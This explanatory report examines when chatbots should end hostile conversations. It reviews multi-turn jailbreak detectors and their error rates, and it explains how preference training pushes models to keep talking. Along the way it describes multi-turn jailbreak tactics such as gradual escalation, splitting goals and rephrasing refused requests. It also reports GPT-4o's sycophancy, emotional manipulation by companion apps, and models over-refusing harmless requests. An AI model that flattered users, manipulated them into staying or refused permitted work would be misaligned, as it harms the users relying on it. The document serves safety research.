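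To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and generated four replies to each prompt with every model. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and separately compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. In both comparisons, the model with safe-completion training was more helpful overall and safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Its violations were also less severe. On openly malicious prompts, the two experimental models were about equally safe.

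The experimental pair is stronger evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the evaluation. A language model did much of the grading, alongside human reviewers. The direction of the results is plausible, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. Other researchers have kept the older boundary between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, tries to make the reply more explanatory and constructive within that boundary.

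Intent also matters in extreme cases under OpenAI's policy. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should disengage with a courteous refusal, even if he asks only for general information that would otherwise be allowed. Here "disengage" means that the model declines the request but the conversation stays open.

Safe completion helps least when the harm is spread over many turns, because the reward applies to one reply at a time and doesn't account for what a user has already collected. Ten general answers can each be acceptable but dangerous in combination. A scoring model given the earlier conversation could in principle penalize the reply that made the combination dangerous, but it would then have to assess where the conversation was heading, which again requires inferring intent.

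The reward also gives a model little reason to end the conversation. An unconditional goodbye is safe, but it offers no help or alternatives, so it would presumably score low on helpfulness. A refusal that suggests another topic would score higher.

### One turn, one conversation, several conversations

A detector that scores one turn at a time is fast and takes little compute. It catches people who state a harmful aim, but it does badly when no single message contains the aim. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in its training data into patterns. Some users begin with an innocent subject and gradually steer toward a harmful one. Others split a harmful goal into questions that look harmless separately, or rephrase a refused request until the model complies. When a user rephrases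 a refused request, the strongest evidence is the earlier refusal, which a detector misses if it reads only the newest message.

A conversation-level detector takes the whole conversation as input, or as much of it as fits. It can detect when a user returns to a refused subject or asks increasingly specific questions. Context can also make a user seem less suspicious. If the nurse has spent ten messages discussing a patient's chart, her question about the dangerous dose looks much less alarming than it would alone.

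Some patterns appear only across several conversations. If a user asks each part of a question in a new conversation, no single conversation looks hostile. To find him, the provider has to keep conversations and compare those from the same account, which takes some privacy away from innocent users. This method fails if he uses several accounts that the provider can't link. Each additional conversation is also another chance for a false alarm. None of the detectors described below works across conversations, so their error rates don't apply to this kind of user.

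Detectors also differ in what they flag. Some flag any attempt to elicit harmful content, while others flag only conversations in which the model has produced it. In the training data that Hu and colleagues used, a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if the user manipulated the model into producing harmful content, so a conversation in which the model refuses a hostile user 20 times counts as safe. This definition is sensible for finding the model's failures but poorly suited to deciding when to end a chat, since the best time to end one is before the model produces harmful content.

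### How a conversation-level detector works

The detector from Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, a security company, is a good example of the general design. It encodes each turn, combines the turns and scores the whole conversation.

It first keeps only the most recent 24 turns of the conversation, counting the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately, and cuts each turn to at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A small language model then encodes each turn separately, with a marker showing who is speaking. This produces a list of 768 numbers that summarises the turn and a similar list for each token in it.

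A second network takes the turn summaries in order and combines them using attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each item when interpreting the others. This lets it relate a question in turn 15 to a refusal in turn 6. It can also go back to the individual tokens of any turn, in case the evidence lies in a particular phrase. The network then outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and flags the conversation if the probability reaches a set threshold, which was 0.5 in the main test.

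Encoding the turns separately saves a lot of computation. Twenty-four turns of 256 tokens make 6,144 tokens, and attention across all of them would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in every layer. Attention within each turn compares about 1.6 million pairs across all 24 turns, and combining the summaries adds little computation.

Most of the benefit comes from how the network combines the turns. When Hu and colleagues replaced that step with a plain average of the summaries, the detection rate fell from 92.1 to 75.6 percent and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.8 to 4.6 percent. An average gives every turn equal weight, so many harmless turns can outweigh a few revealing ones.

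The same design can run during a conversation. It produces a new probability after each turn, and the system acts as soon as one crosses the threshold. But the published error rates are for a single decision per conversation, so they don't show how early the detector would have acted or how often it would have raised a false alarm along the way.

### What the 2026 tests found

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with F1, the score that Guey and colleagues used to check their automated judges. It combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flags that are right:

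F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

The Zscaler detector had a precision of 95.9 percent and a detection rate of 92.1 percent, which gives 0.94.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses explicit rules instead of a trained network. It uses fixed text patterns to check up to 15 yes-or-no facts about each exchange, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the reply contains procedural detail. Ten rules then forbid certain combinations of these facts. One rule applies if the user states a harmful aim in one exchange and asks the model to continue in the next, and the model replies with specific help.

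*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) describes a method that compares new texts with prototypes, or typical examples, of harmful and benign text. The method represents each text as a point in space and trains this representation to separate harmful texts from benign ones. It uses the centres of the clusters on each side as prototypes, and flags a new text if the text lies sufficiently closer to a harmful prototype than to a benign one.

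The developers of each system also ran the tests:

| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's hierarchical detector | 14,038 conversations from several collections, partly synthetic | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector by Zscaler | The same | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| SpecGuard | SafeDialBench, 7,241 conversations in Chinese and English | 97.6% | 6.7% | 0.962 |
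| SpecGuard | SafeMTData, 2,834 conversations in English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 |
| Prototype method, current message only | TomGibbs, 896 examples | 93.7% | 51.2% | 0.839 |
| Prototype method, all the user's messages so far | The same | 95.8% | 22.0% | 0.919 |

The F1 values for the prototype method are calculated from its published error rates. Rows with different test data aren't comparable, because one dataset may contain much harder cases than another.

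Hu and colleagues report that their detector's F1 is 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest system they compared it with. But the precision and detection rate they give for Claude imply an F1 of 0.840, so one of their figures must be wrong, and the true lead may be 0.10. Their detector also had the advantage of training on nearly 100,000 conversations, including some from the same collections as the test, while Claude is a general-purpose model. The researchers removed duplicates between the training and test data, which prevents the detector from memorising test conversations but not from becoming familiar with their style.

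SpecGuard's figures for SafeDialBench are averages across Chinese and English, but its false alarm rate differed between the two. It flagged 10.7 percent of the innocent conversations in English, nearly four times the 2.8 percent it flagged in Chinese. In English, the rules that span two exchanges found 172 more of the harmful conversations and added only 14 false alarms.

Every SpecGuard rule requires that the model has given substantive help, so the system can't identify a hostile user whose requests are all refused. According to Li and colleagues, it can check each new reply before releasing it, which would stop harmful text from reaching the user and makes the system a good basis for blocking replies. Each alarm also includes the rule and the turns that triggered it, which helps reviewers.

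The TomGibbs data used by Qiu and Li contain many innocent examples with toxic vocabulary, which makes them a hard test of whether a method can distinguish harmful intent from a harmful-sounding topic. The prototype method wrongly flagged 51 percent of the innocent conversations when it had only the current message. When it had all the user's messages so far, it missed fewer of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the innocent ones, which is still far too many for most purposes. It did worse on datasets to which Qiu and Li had not adapted it, where on average it flagged 33 percent of the benign examples and missed 26 percent of the harmful ones.

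### A detector that fails on real conversations

Giving a filter more of the conversation history doesn't always help. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues at the University of Louisville (2026) tested GradSafe, one of the six filters in the CISPA study, on dialogue. One of them, Minghong Fang, had helped develop GradSafe.

GradSafe uses the chat model's own parameters to detect harmful prompts. It pairs the user's text with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which training would adjust the parameters to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches that direction. Running it requires access to the model's parameters.

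The Louisville researchers applied GradSafe to 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, using a sliding window of up to three user messages and keeping the highest score. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

The AUC was 0.98 against 183 innocent conversations written by a language model, but fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that flagged 9 percent of the synthetic conversations flagged 91 percent of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not all of these flags were necessarily false alarms, but a provider that relied on the synthetic test to decide which conversations to end would have ended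 nearly all of them.

In this test GradSafe did best with one message at a time, with an AUC of 0.81, and worse with the user's whole history, at 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless messages, which add to the gradient and pull it away from the harmful direction. Qiu and Li got the opposite result, but the two methods use history differently, and the prototype method had been trained on the kind of attack it was tested on, in which the instructions are spread over several messages. On a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GradSafe did slightly better with the full history, but no version had an AUC above 0.6. Whether more context helps therefore depends on the detector, the model and the attack.

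GradSafe failed to detect gradual attacks. The Louisville group used an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates, and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. When GradSafe scored one message at a time, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. When it scored three together, the AUC fell to 0.31, so it usually rated the attackers' messages as less risky than those of ordinary users. The harmful content was mostly in the chatbot's replies, which GradSafe didn't use. LlamaGuard did even worse when given only the user's messages, although it was designed to process replies as well.

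Xin and colleagues reported that GradSafe flagged 97 percent of prompts from the same type of attack. They counted all attempts, including failed ones, which may be more blatant. A detector with a low AUC can also have a high detection rate if its threshold is so low that it flags most innocent conversations too.

### Rare attackers and many turns

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hostile users are rare. About 55 percent of the SafeDialBench conversations are harmful, and a real chat service must have far fewer. Suppose that 1,000 out of one million conversations are hostile and that SpecGuard's average error rates carry over unchanged. The result would be:

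| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hostile conversations | 976 | 24 |
| 999,000 innocent conversations | about 66,900 | about 932,100 |

Of roughly 67,900 flags, 976 are correct, or 1.4 percent. If the provider ended every flagged conversation, it would turn away about 69 innocent users for each hostile one. The same detector scored an F1 of 0.962 in the test, but its F1 on this mixture would be 0.03, because F1 depends on precision, which falls when hostile conversations are rarer. The Zscaler detector has a lower false-alarm rate, and about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

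For half its flags to be right, SpecGuard could raise no more than 976 false alarms among the 999,000 innocent conversations. That is a rate of about 0.1 percent, one sixty-ninth of its actual rate. Catching more hostile conversations would help much less. If SpecGuard caught all of them, its precision would rise only from 1.44 to 1.47 percent. WildGuard, an older filter that Li and colleagues included for comparison, missed about half of the harmful English conversations but flagged only 0.9 percent of the innocent ones, so 5 percent of its flags would be right.

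The rate of 1,000 hostile conversations in a million is an assumption. If 1 percent of conversations were hostile, about 13 percent of SpecGuard's flags would be correct. Some services probably attract more hostile users than others, so a provider has to estimate its own rate before it can interpret any detector's results.

Long conversations add to the problem, because a detector that runs at every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent turns and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 turns is

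1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of turns and its errors are independent, it will flag 26 percent of innocent 30-turn conversations. To keep that rate to 1 percent, it could wrongly flag only about one turn in 3,000. Errors within a conversation usually aren't independent, though, since a detector that wrongly flags a novelist's first question will probably flag the next one too. The true rate is therefore somewhere between 1 and 26 percent, and the mistakes fall mostly on people who discuss sensitive subjects at length.

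Qiu and Li's results show how large the effect can be. Their prototype method flagged 11 percent of the innocent TomGibbs examples when it scored each one once, as a complete prompt. The rate rose to 22 percent when the method scored the accumulated history at every turn and a single flag was enough to flag the whole example. For a conventional classifier built on the same representation, it rose from 11 percent to 100 percent. Repeated scoring is probably only part of the reason, because Qiu and Li had set the thresholds on complete prompts, and fragments of a conversation can look quite different.

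### The accuracy that a warning and an ending require

Instead of ending a flagged conversation, the system could show a warning, ask the user what the information is for, or send the conversation to a second check. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

With the costs in the earlier decision model, ending the chat is better than refusing again once p exceeds 33 percent if persistent users eventually defeat the refusals 30 percent of the time, or 75 percent if they succeed only 5 percent of the time. A warning is much cheaper. Suppose that it costs an honest user 0.05, that the model would otherwise give a hostile user an answer that does 10 of harm, and that one hostile user in ten gives up on seeing the warning. The warning is then worthwhile if

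p × 0.1 × 10 > (1 − p) × 0.05,

which holds when p is above about 5 percent.

If p for a flagged conversation is simply the share of flags that are right, these thresholds translate into false-alarm rates. With one hostile conversation in 1,000 and a detection rate of 97.6 percent, they are:

| Response to a flag | Share of flags that must be right | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
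| Warning | 5% | about 2% |
| Ending, if refusals fail 30% of the time | 33% | about 0.2% |
| Ending, if refusals fail 5% of the time | 75% | about 0.03% |

On these illustrative numbers, ending a conversation requires a false-alarm rate 10 to 60 times lower than issuing a warning does. The Zscaler detector, at 2.8 percent, narrowly misses even the standard for a warning, and SpecGuard, at 6.7 percent, clearly misses it. If one conversation in 100 were hostile, both would be good enough to trigger warnings but not to end conversations.

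A provider can end fewer innocent conversations by acting only on the highest scores, though it will then miss more of the hostile ones. It can also run a second detector on the conversations SpecGuard flags. If that detector confirmed 95 percent of the hostile conversations and only 1 percent of the innocent ones, about 930 correct flags and 670 false ones would remain, so 58 percent of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is optimistic, because both are likely to flag the security tester and the novelist.

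Showing that a detector is accurate enough to end chats would also take more data. The Zscaler benchmark contains 8,182 safe conversations, more than any other test set here. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 0.037 percent, slightly above the strictest figure in the table. The conversations would also have to be real ones from the service where the detector would be used, because GradSafe's threshold transferred badly from synthetic chats to WildChat.

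## How training for helpfulness rewards carrying on

Better detection does not help a model whose threshold for stopping is too high. The main suspected cause of a high threshold is preference training, in which developers use people's choices between replies to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant.

### From choices to rewards

Preference training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, points out that a game supplies its own score. It is hard to write a rule for what makes a good reply, and a system trained on a poor rule may satisfy it without doing what people wanted. Developers therefore ask people to compare replies, and train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer.

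*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with an early assistant. Crowdworkers hired online chatted with the model and saw two possible replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there.

Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices. A reward model reads a conversation and a reply and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two replies' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other:

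P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two replies have the same score, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A scores two points more than B, people should choose A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

In the last step, the chat model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a chat model that chases its scores too far can end up writing things that score well and that people dislike. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

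total reward = r − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the chat model being trained, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models assign probabilities to text, and is zero if they are identical. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for diverging from π₀. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. A gap of 0.1 moves the predicted preference from 50 to only 52.5 percent, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In their training, it did very little to stop the chat model from shifting towards whatever the reward model scored highly.

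Neither formula has a term for whether a conversation continues, so any pressure to continue must come from the people who choose between responses, the stretch of conversation each reward covers, or the examples in the training data.

### Raters mark refusals down

There is good evidence that people who compare replies tend to vote against refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. Pasch separated refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model lacked the information or ability to answer. According to the summary in Kireyev's *RAW* (2026), ethical refusals won 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for ordinary replies. The ordinary rate is presumably below half because the site allows ties. Kireyev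 also notes that the comparison makes no causal adjustment, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of prompt that attract refusals.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how such votes would affect training. If a reward model reproduced these win rates, with ties counted as losses, it would score an ethical refusal about 1.9 points below a typical reply, a much larger gap than a drift penalty of less than 0.1.

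People also seem to pay little attention to the user's intent when they judge a chatbot's refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies, with harmful motives behind only some of the requests. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a reply, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04 percent. Participants rated direct refusals worst, and giving general information without actionable detail instead cut negative perceptions by more than half. A reward model trained on judgements like these would learn to give refusals lower scores almost regardless of the user's intent.

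Some developers write the penalty for refusing into their rating instructions. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies preference training to models that handle images as well as text, has raters ignore safety when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A simple refusal with no explanation gets 0, and a message that ends the conversation unconditionally presumably would too. Scoring helpfulness separately from safety is reasonable, provided that the final reward also includes a safety score with enough weight.

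The same preference appears when safety isn't involved. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examined refusals by a system that didn't know the answer, and found that users may prefer a wrong answer to none. It warns that training on immediate satisfaction could push models to answer when they should abstain.

Instructions to raters can also reverse the preference against refusals. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies. Training then treated that reply as the worse one. Bai and colleagues write that a model could probably score very well on such prompts by saying that it can't answer. When another language model judges the replies, as is now common, it tends to rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do. So people's dislike of refusals influences training mainly when a developer asks them what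 is helpful or what they like.

All of this concerns refusals. It is an inference, though a natural one, that raters would dislike a closed conversation at least as much.

### The reward stops at the end of the reply

Developers have documented that they reward models for single replies. In Anthropic's procedure, the chat model wrote one reply to each prompt and received a score at the end of that reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

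The implication for ending conversations is an inference, which can be illustrated with the man who has asked five times for help getting into his former partner's email. The model could refuse again and offer to help with something else, or it could end the conversation permanently. If the reward model gave the refusal 1 point and the ending 0.4, training on single replies would favour the refusal.

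If the man still has a 30 percent chance of succeeding after a refusal, and success does 10 points of harm, the refusal is worth 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2 over the whole conversation. The goodbye is still worth 0.4, assuming it ends the matter. With these invented numbers, a reward covering the whole conversation would be higher for leaving whenever the chance of later success was above 6 percent. A reward for the fifth reply alone would always be higher for refusing, because the harm comes after that reply is scored.

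Training doesn't ignore the later harm entirely. If the model gives in on the eleventh turn and that turn turns up in the training data, the reward model can mark that reply down. But this teaches the model to refuse on the eleventh turn, and gives it no reason to have left on the fifth. (If the lesson worked perfectly, the man would never get through and leaving would be pointless.)

The definition of a helpful reply can add to the effect. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, part of the helpfulness score, which Yuan and colleagues call indirect, rewards relevant alternatives and well-reasoned refusals. The highest-scoring refusal is therefore one that encourages the user to send another message.

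Developers publish little about their current rewards, and some may already score whole conversations. If they do, this part of the argument is weaker for their models.

### Few examples of an assistant leaving

The third route is the least certain, because nobody seems to have published how many training conversations end with the assistant leaving. There are probably few, because of how developers collect them. In Anthropic's interface, the worker chose a reply and then wrote the next message, so the worker decided when to stop. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, which is too short to show a user returning after five refusals.

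When a worker compares two replies and neither ends the conversation, the worker can't express a view on ending it. The reward model then has to extrapolate its score for a goodbye from examples of other kinds of replies. The chat model also rarely produces a goodbye during training, so even a high score would have little effect.

Bai and colleagues describe a related gap in their harmlessness data. Because workers always picked the more harmful reply, conversations moved in a harmful direction, and after the first turn the model never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain the problem with such a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. The gap that concerned them was the lack of such explanations, not of examples where the model ends the conversation. A hostage negotiator tries to keep the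 other person talking, so filling the gap as they hoped would have added more examples of continuing the conversation.

### When the weights change

Helpfulness and safety have been in conflict since the first language-model assistants. Anthropic collected separate data for each, starting with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, usually predicting the opposite of what people chose. Chat models trained purely for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Training on a mixture of the two sets largely solved the problem, and larger reward models were less affected by the proportions, so the trade-off was already manageable in 2022.

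A more recent experiment varied the weight on user feedback directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's Llama model to earn heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which ones would, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users:

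| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model partly explains the fall, because it sometimes penalised valid refusals, as users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with only marginal success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. They show the fall only on a chart and give no refusal rates, so the experiment supports the claim that training on hearts lowers safety but doesn't establish by how much.

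The last column of the table fits poorly with the theory that user feedback rewards carrying on. The more weight Meta put on hearts, the more often the model said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye whether or not the chat was over. In one example, it said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

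These goodbyes would not protect anyone from a hostile user. They went mostly to people whose messages were unclear, and they were soft withdrawals at best, since the model usually added that it would be there if the person needed anything. But they show that whether training pushes a model to continue or end a conversation depends on which signal the developer picks. A reward for long conversations would presumably have had the opposite effect. The goodbyes also suggest that models readily learn to end conversations when they are rewarded for it.

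### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the clearest case in a major product of training for user satisfaction weakening other training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and saw over the following weekend that the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, 28 April.

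OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

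Even a lightly weighted reward can weaken another. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores 1 higher on users' ratings. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the user score, the flattering reply earns the higher total once w exceeds 0.3. This can happen without anyone lowering the primary reward or deciding that honesty matters less. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

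The same arithmetic explains why refusals might survive an episode like this. If refusing to help with a bomb beats helping by 5 points on the primary signal and loses by 1 on users' ratings, w would have to exceed 5 before training favoured helping. As w rises, behaviours with narrow margins change first. Decisions about when to end a suspicious conversation probably have narrow margins, though nobody has measured them.

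The episode therefore shows that rewarding user satisfaction, together with other changes, can degrade behaviour that matters for safety in a very widely used product. It doesn't show that the model refused fewer harmful requests. OpenAI says that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and the update presumably passed them. OpenAI also didn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, or discuss how conversations ended.

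OpenAI's pre-launch checks for the update did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had used user satisfaction to train the model, and then relied partly on user satisfaction to judge whether the training had worked. The same kind of test would count against a model that ended suspicious conversations more often, because the users it cut off would register as dissatisfied.

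### The business reasons to keep people talking

A company can also want long conversations because it earns money from them. This commercial pressure is separate from training pressure, which would exist even in a free model built by a university, as long as people rated its replies. Both pressures apply when a company chooses a reward because it predicts revenue or return visits. Meta's choice of hearts as a reward is a mild example. Han and colleagues chose them partly because a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week.

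Kireyev, at the London School of Economics, has estimated how many users leave because of a refusal. A model's output is usually partly random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt that it answers on another occasion. Kireyev used public logs of 15 models to isolate the effect of refusal by comparing users who sent nearly identical prompts, some of which were refused and some answered. He checked whether each user sent another message after the first reply.

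Thirteen of the comparisons were precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a pool selected for risky prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, and Kireyev's adjustment for this shrank the gap for Koala, an older model, from 21 points to 3.

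In one pool of risky GPT-3.5 conversations, by contrast, the estimate was positive, at 8.2 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Kireyev found that 78 percent of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17 percent of these messages, compared with about 5 percent after the model had complied. If this is typical of hostile users, then when a model refuses but continues the conversation, some ordinary users give up while those most determined to get harmful help try again.

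These figures come mostly from older models, on platforms whose users were often enthusiasts and testers, and they measure whether users sent one more message rather than whether they cancelled subscriptions. They make it plausible that a company would worry about refusals, which Kireyev calls a "churn driver", but they don't show that any company trained its model to refuse less for that reason. There is also some evidence that customers tolerate refusals. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which also uses votes between paired replies, finds that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones but give higher-quality replies and hold larger market shares.

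The most direct evidence of software working against an ending comes from companion apps, where people chat with an artificial friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of them. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 answers to these farewells from each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret:

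| App | Farewells met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4 percent. To test whether such messages work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those told that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they left sent 3.60. People stayed out of curiosity, and they replied to the more controlling messages out of anger, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. Three quarters of those whose later messages the researchers analysed said again that they wanted to leave.

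The companies behind the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a motive to manipulate users. Flourish, which produced no manipulation, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as support for the idea that a company's aims shape its app, but Flourish is only one app. The audit also doesn't show where the messages come from. A company might have written them into the companion's instructions or rewarded them in training, or the model might be imitating clingy characters in fiction. In a later experiment in the same paper, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, so they also carry a commercial risk.

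General assistants are a different kind of product, and there is less evidence about them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 dark patterns, or designs that steer users against their own interests, that could occur in chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the list was drawn from hundreds of patterns that researchers had documented in other technologies. It therefore shows which patterns are possible in chatbots, but not how often they occur.

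Michal Luria, one of the report's authors, told Straight Arrow for its article *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* that companies' financial incentives require keeping users engaged. She recommends "more natural ways out of the conversation", such as chances to pause or stop, instead of constant offers of more help. She is concerned about users who can't stop talking to chatbots. But an assistant that ends every reply with another offer will also make that offer to someone it has just refused, whether it got the habit from a business plan or from raters who liked it.

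A company gains little from keeping a would-be poisoner as a customer and could lose a lot if he succeeds. So commercial pressure probably affects hostile users mainly as a side effect of features meant for everyone.

### The objection from over-refusal

Models also refuse many harmless requests, which seems at odds with training that pushes them hard to please. Early on, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since refusing is easier to learn than answering well. They partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

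Over-refusal still happens. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so often. When the choice was meant to benefit a human, 69 percent of calls ended in refusal. In one task about autonomy, the rate was 89 percent when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the certain outcome did, so the wording seems to have mattered more than the decision. The refusals came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, so they may reflect the filter more than how Anthropic trained the model.

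Several recent experiments have measured how changes to training data affect refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained two models to refuse certain political prompts, then added pairs of similar but acceptable prompts for the models to answer. Wrongful refusals near the boundary fell by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in the other, while the share of prompts correctly refused fell by only 3 and 4 points. At least on this narrow subject, much of the supposed conflict between helpfulness and safety came from training data that had not shown the models where the boundary was.

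Other work supports this. Models come to associate certain features of harmful training examples with refusing, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) built harmless examples that share those features. Models trained with 248 of them refused fewer innocent requests than models trained with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for declining, without the refusal statement, and got fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. Timing may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more benign requests when safety measures came earlier in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

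These results are good evidence against the view that preference training simply makes models compliant, but weaker evidence against the claim that it makes them carry on. Refusing a request and ending a conversation are separate decisions with separate thresholds, so a model that refuses too readily can still be too slow to end a conversation. Claude Fable 5, for example, mostly stopped working for abusive users but never ended the conversation.

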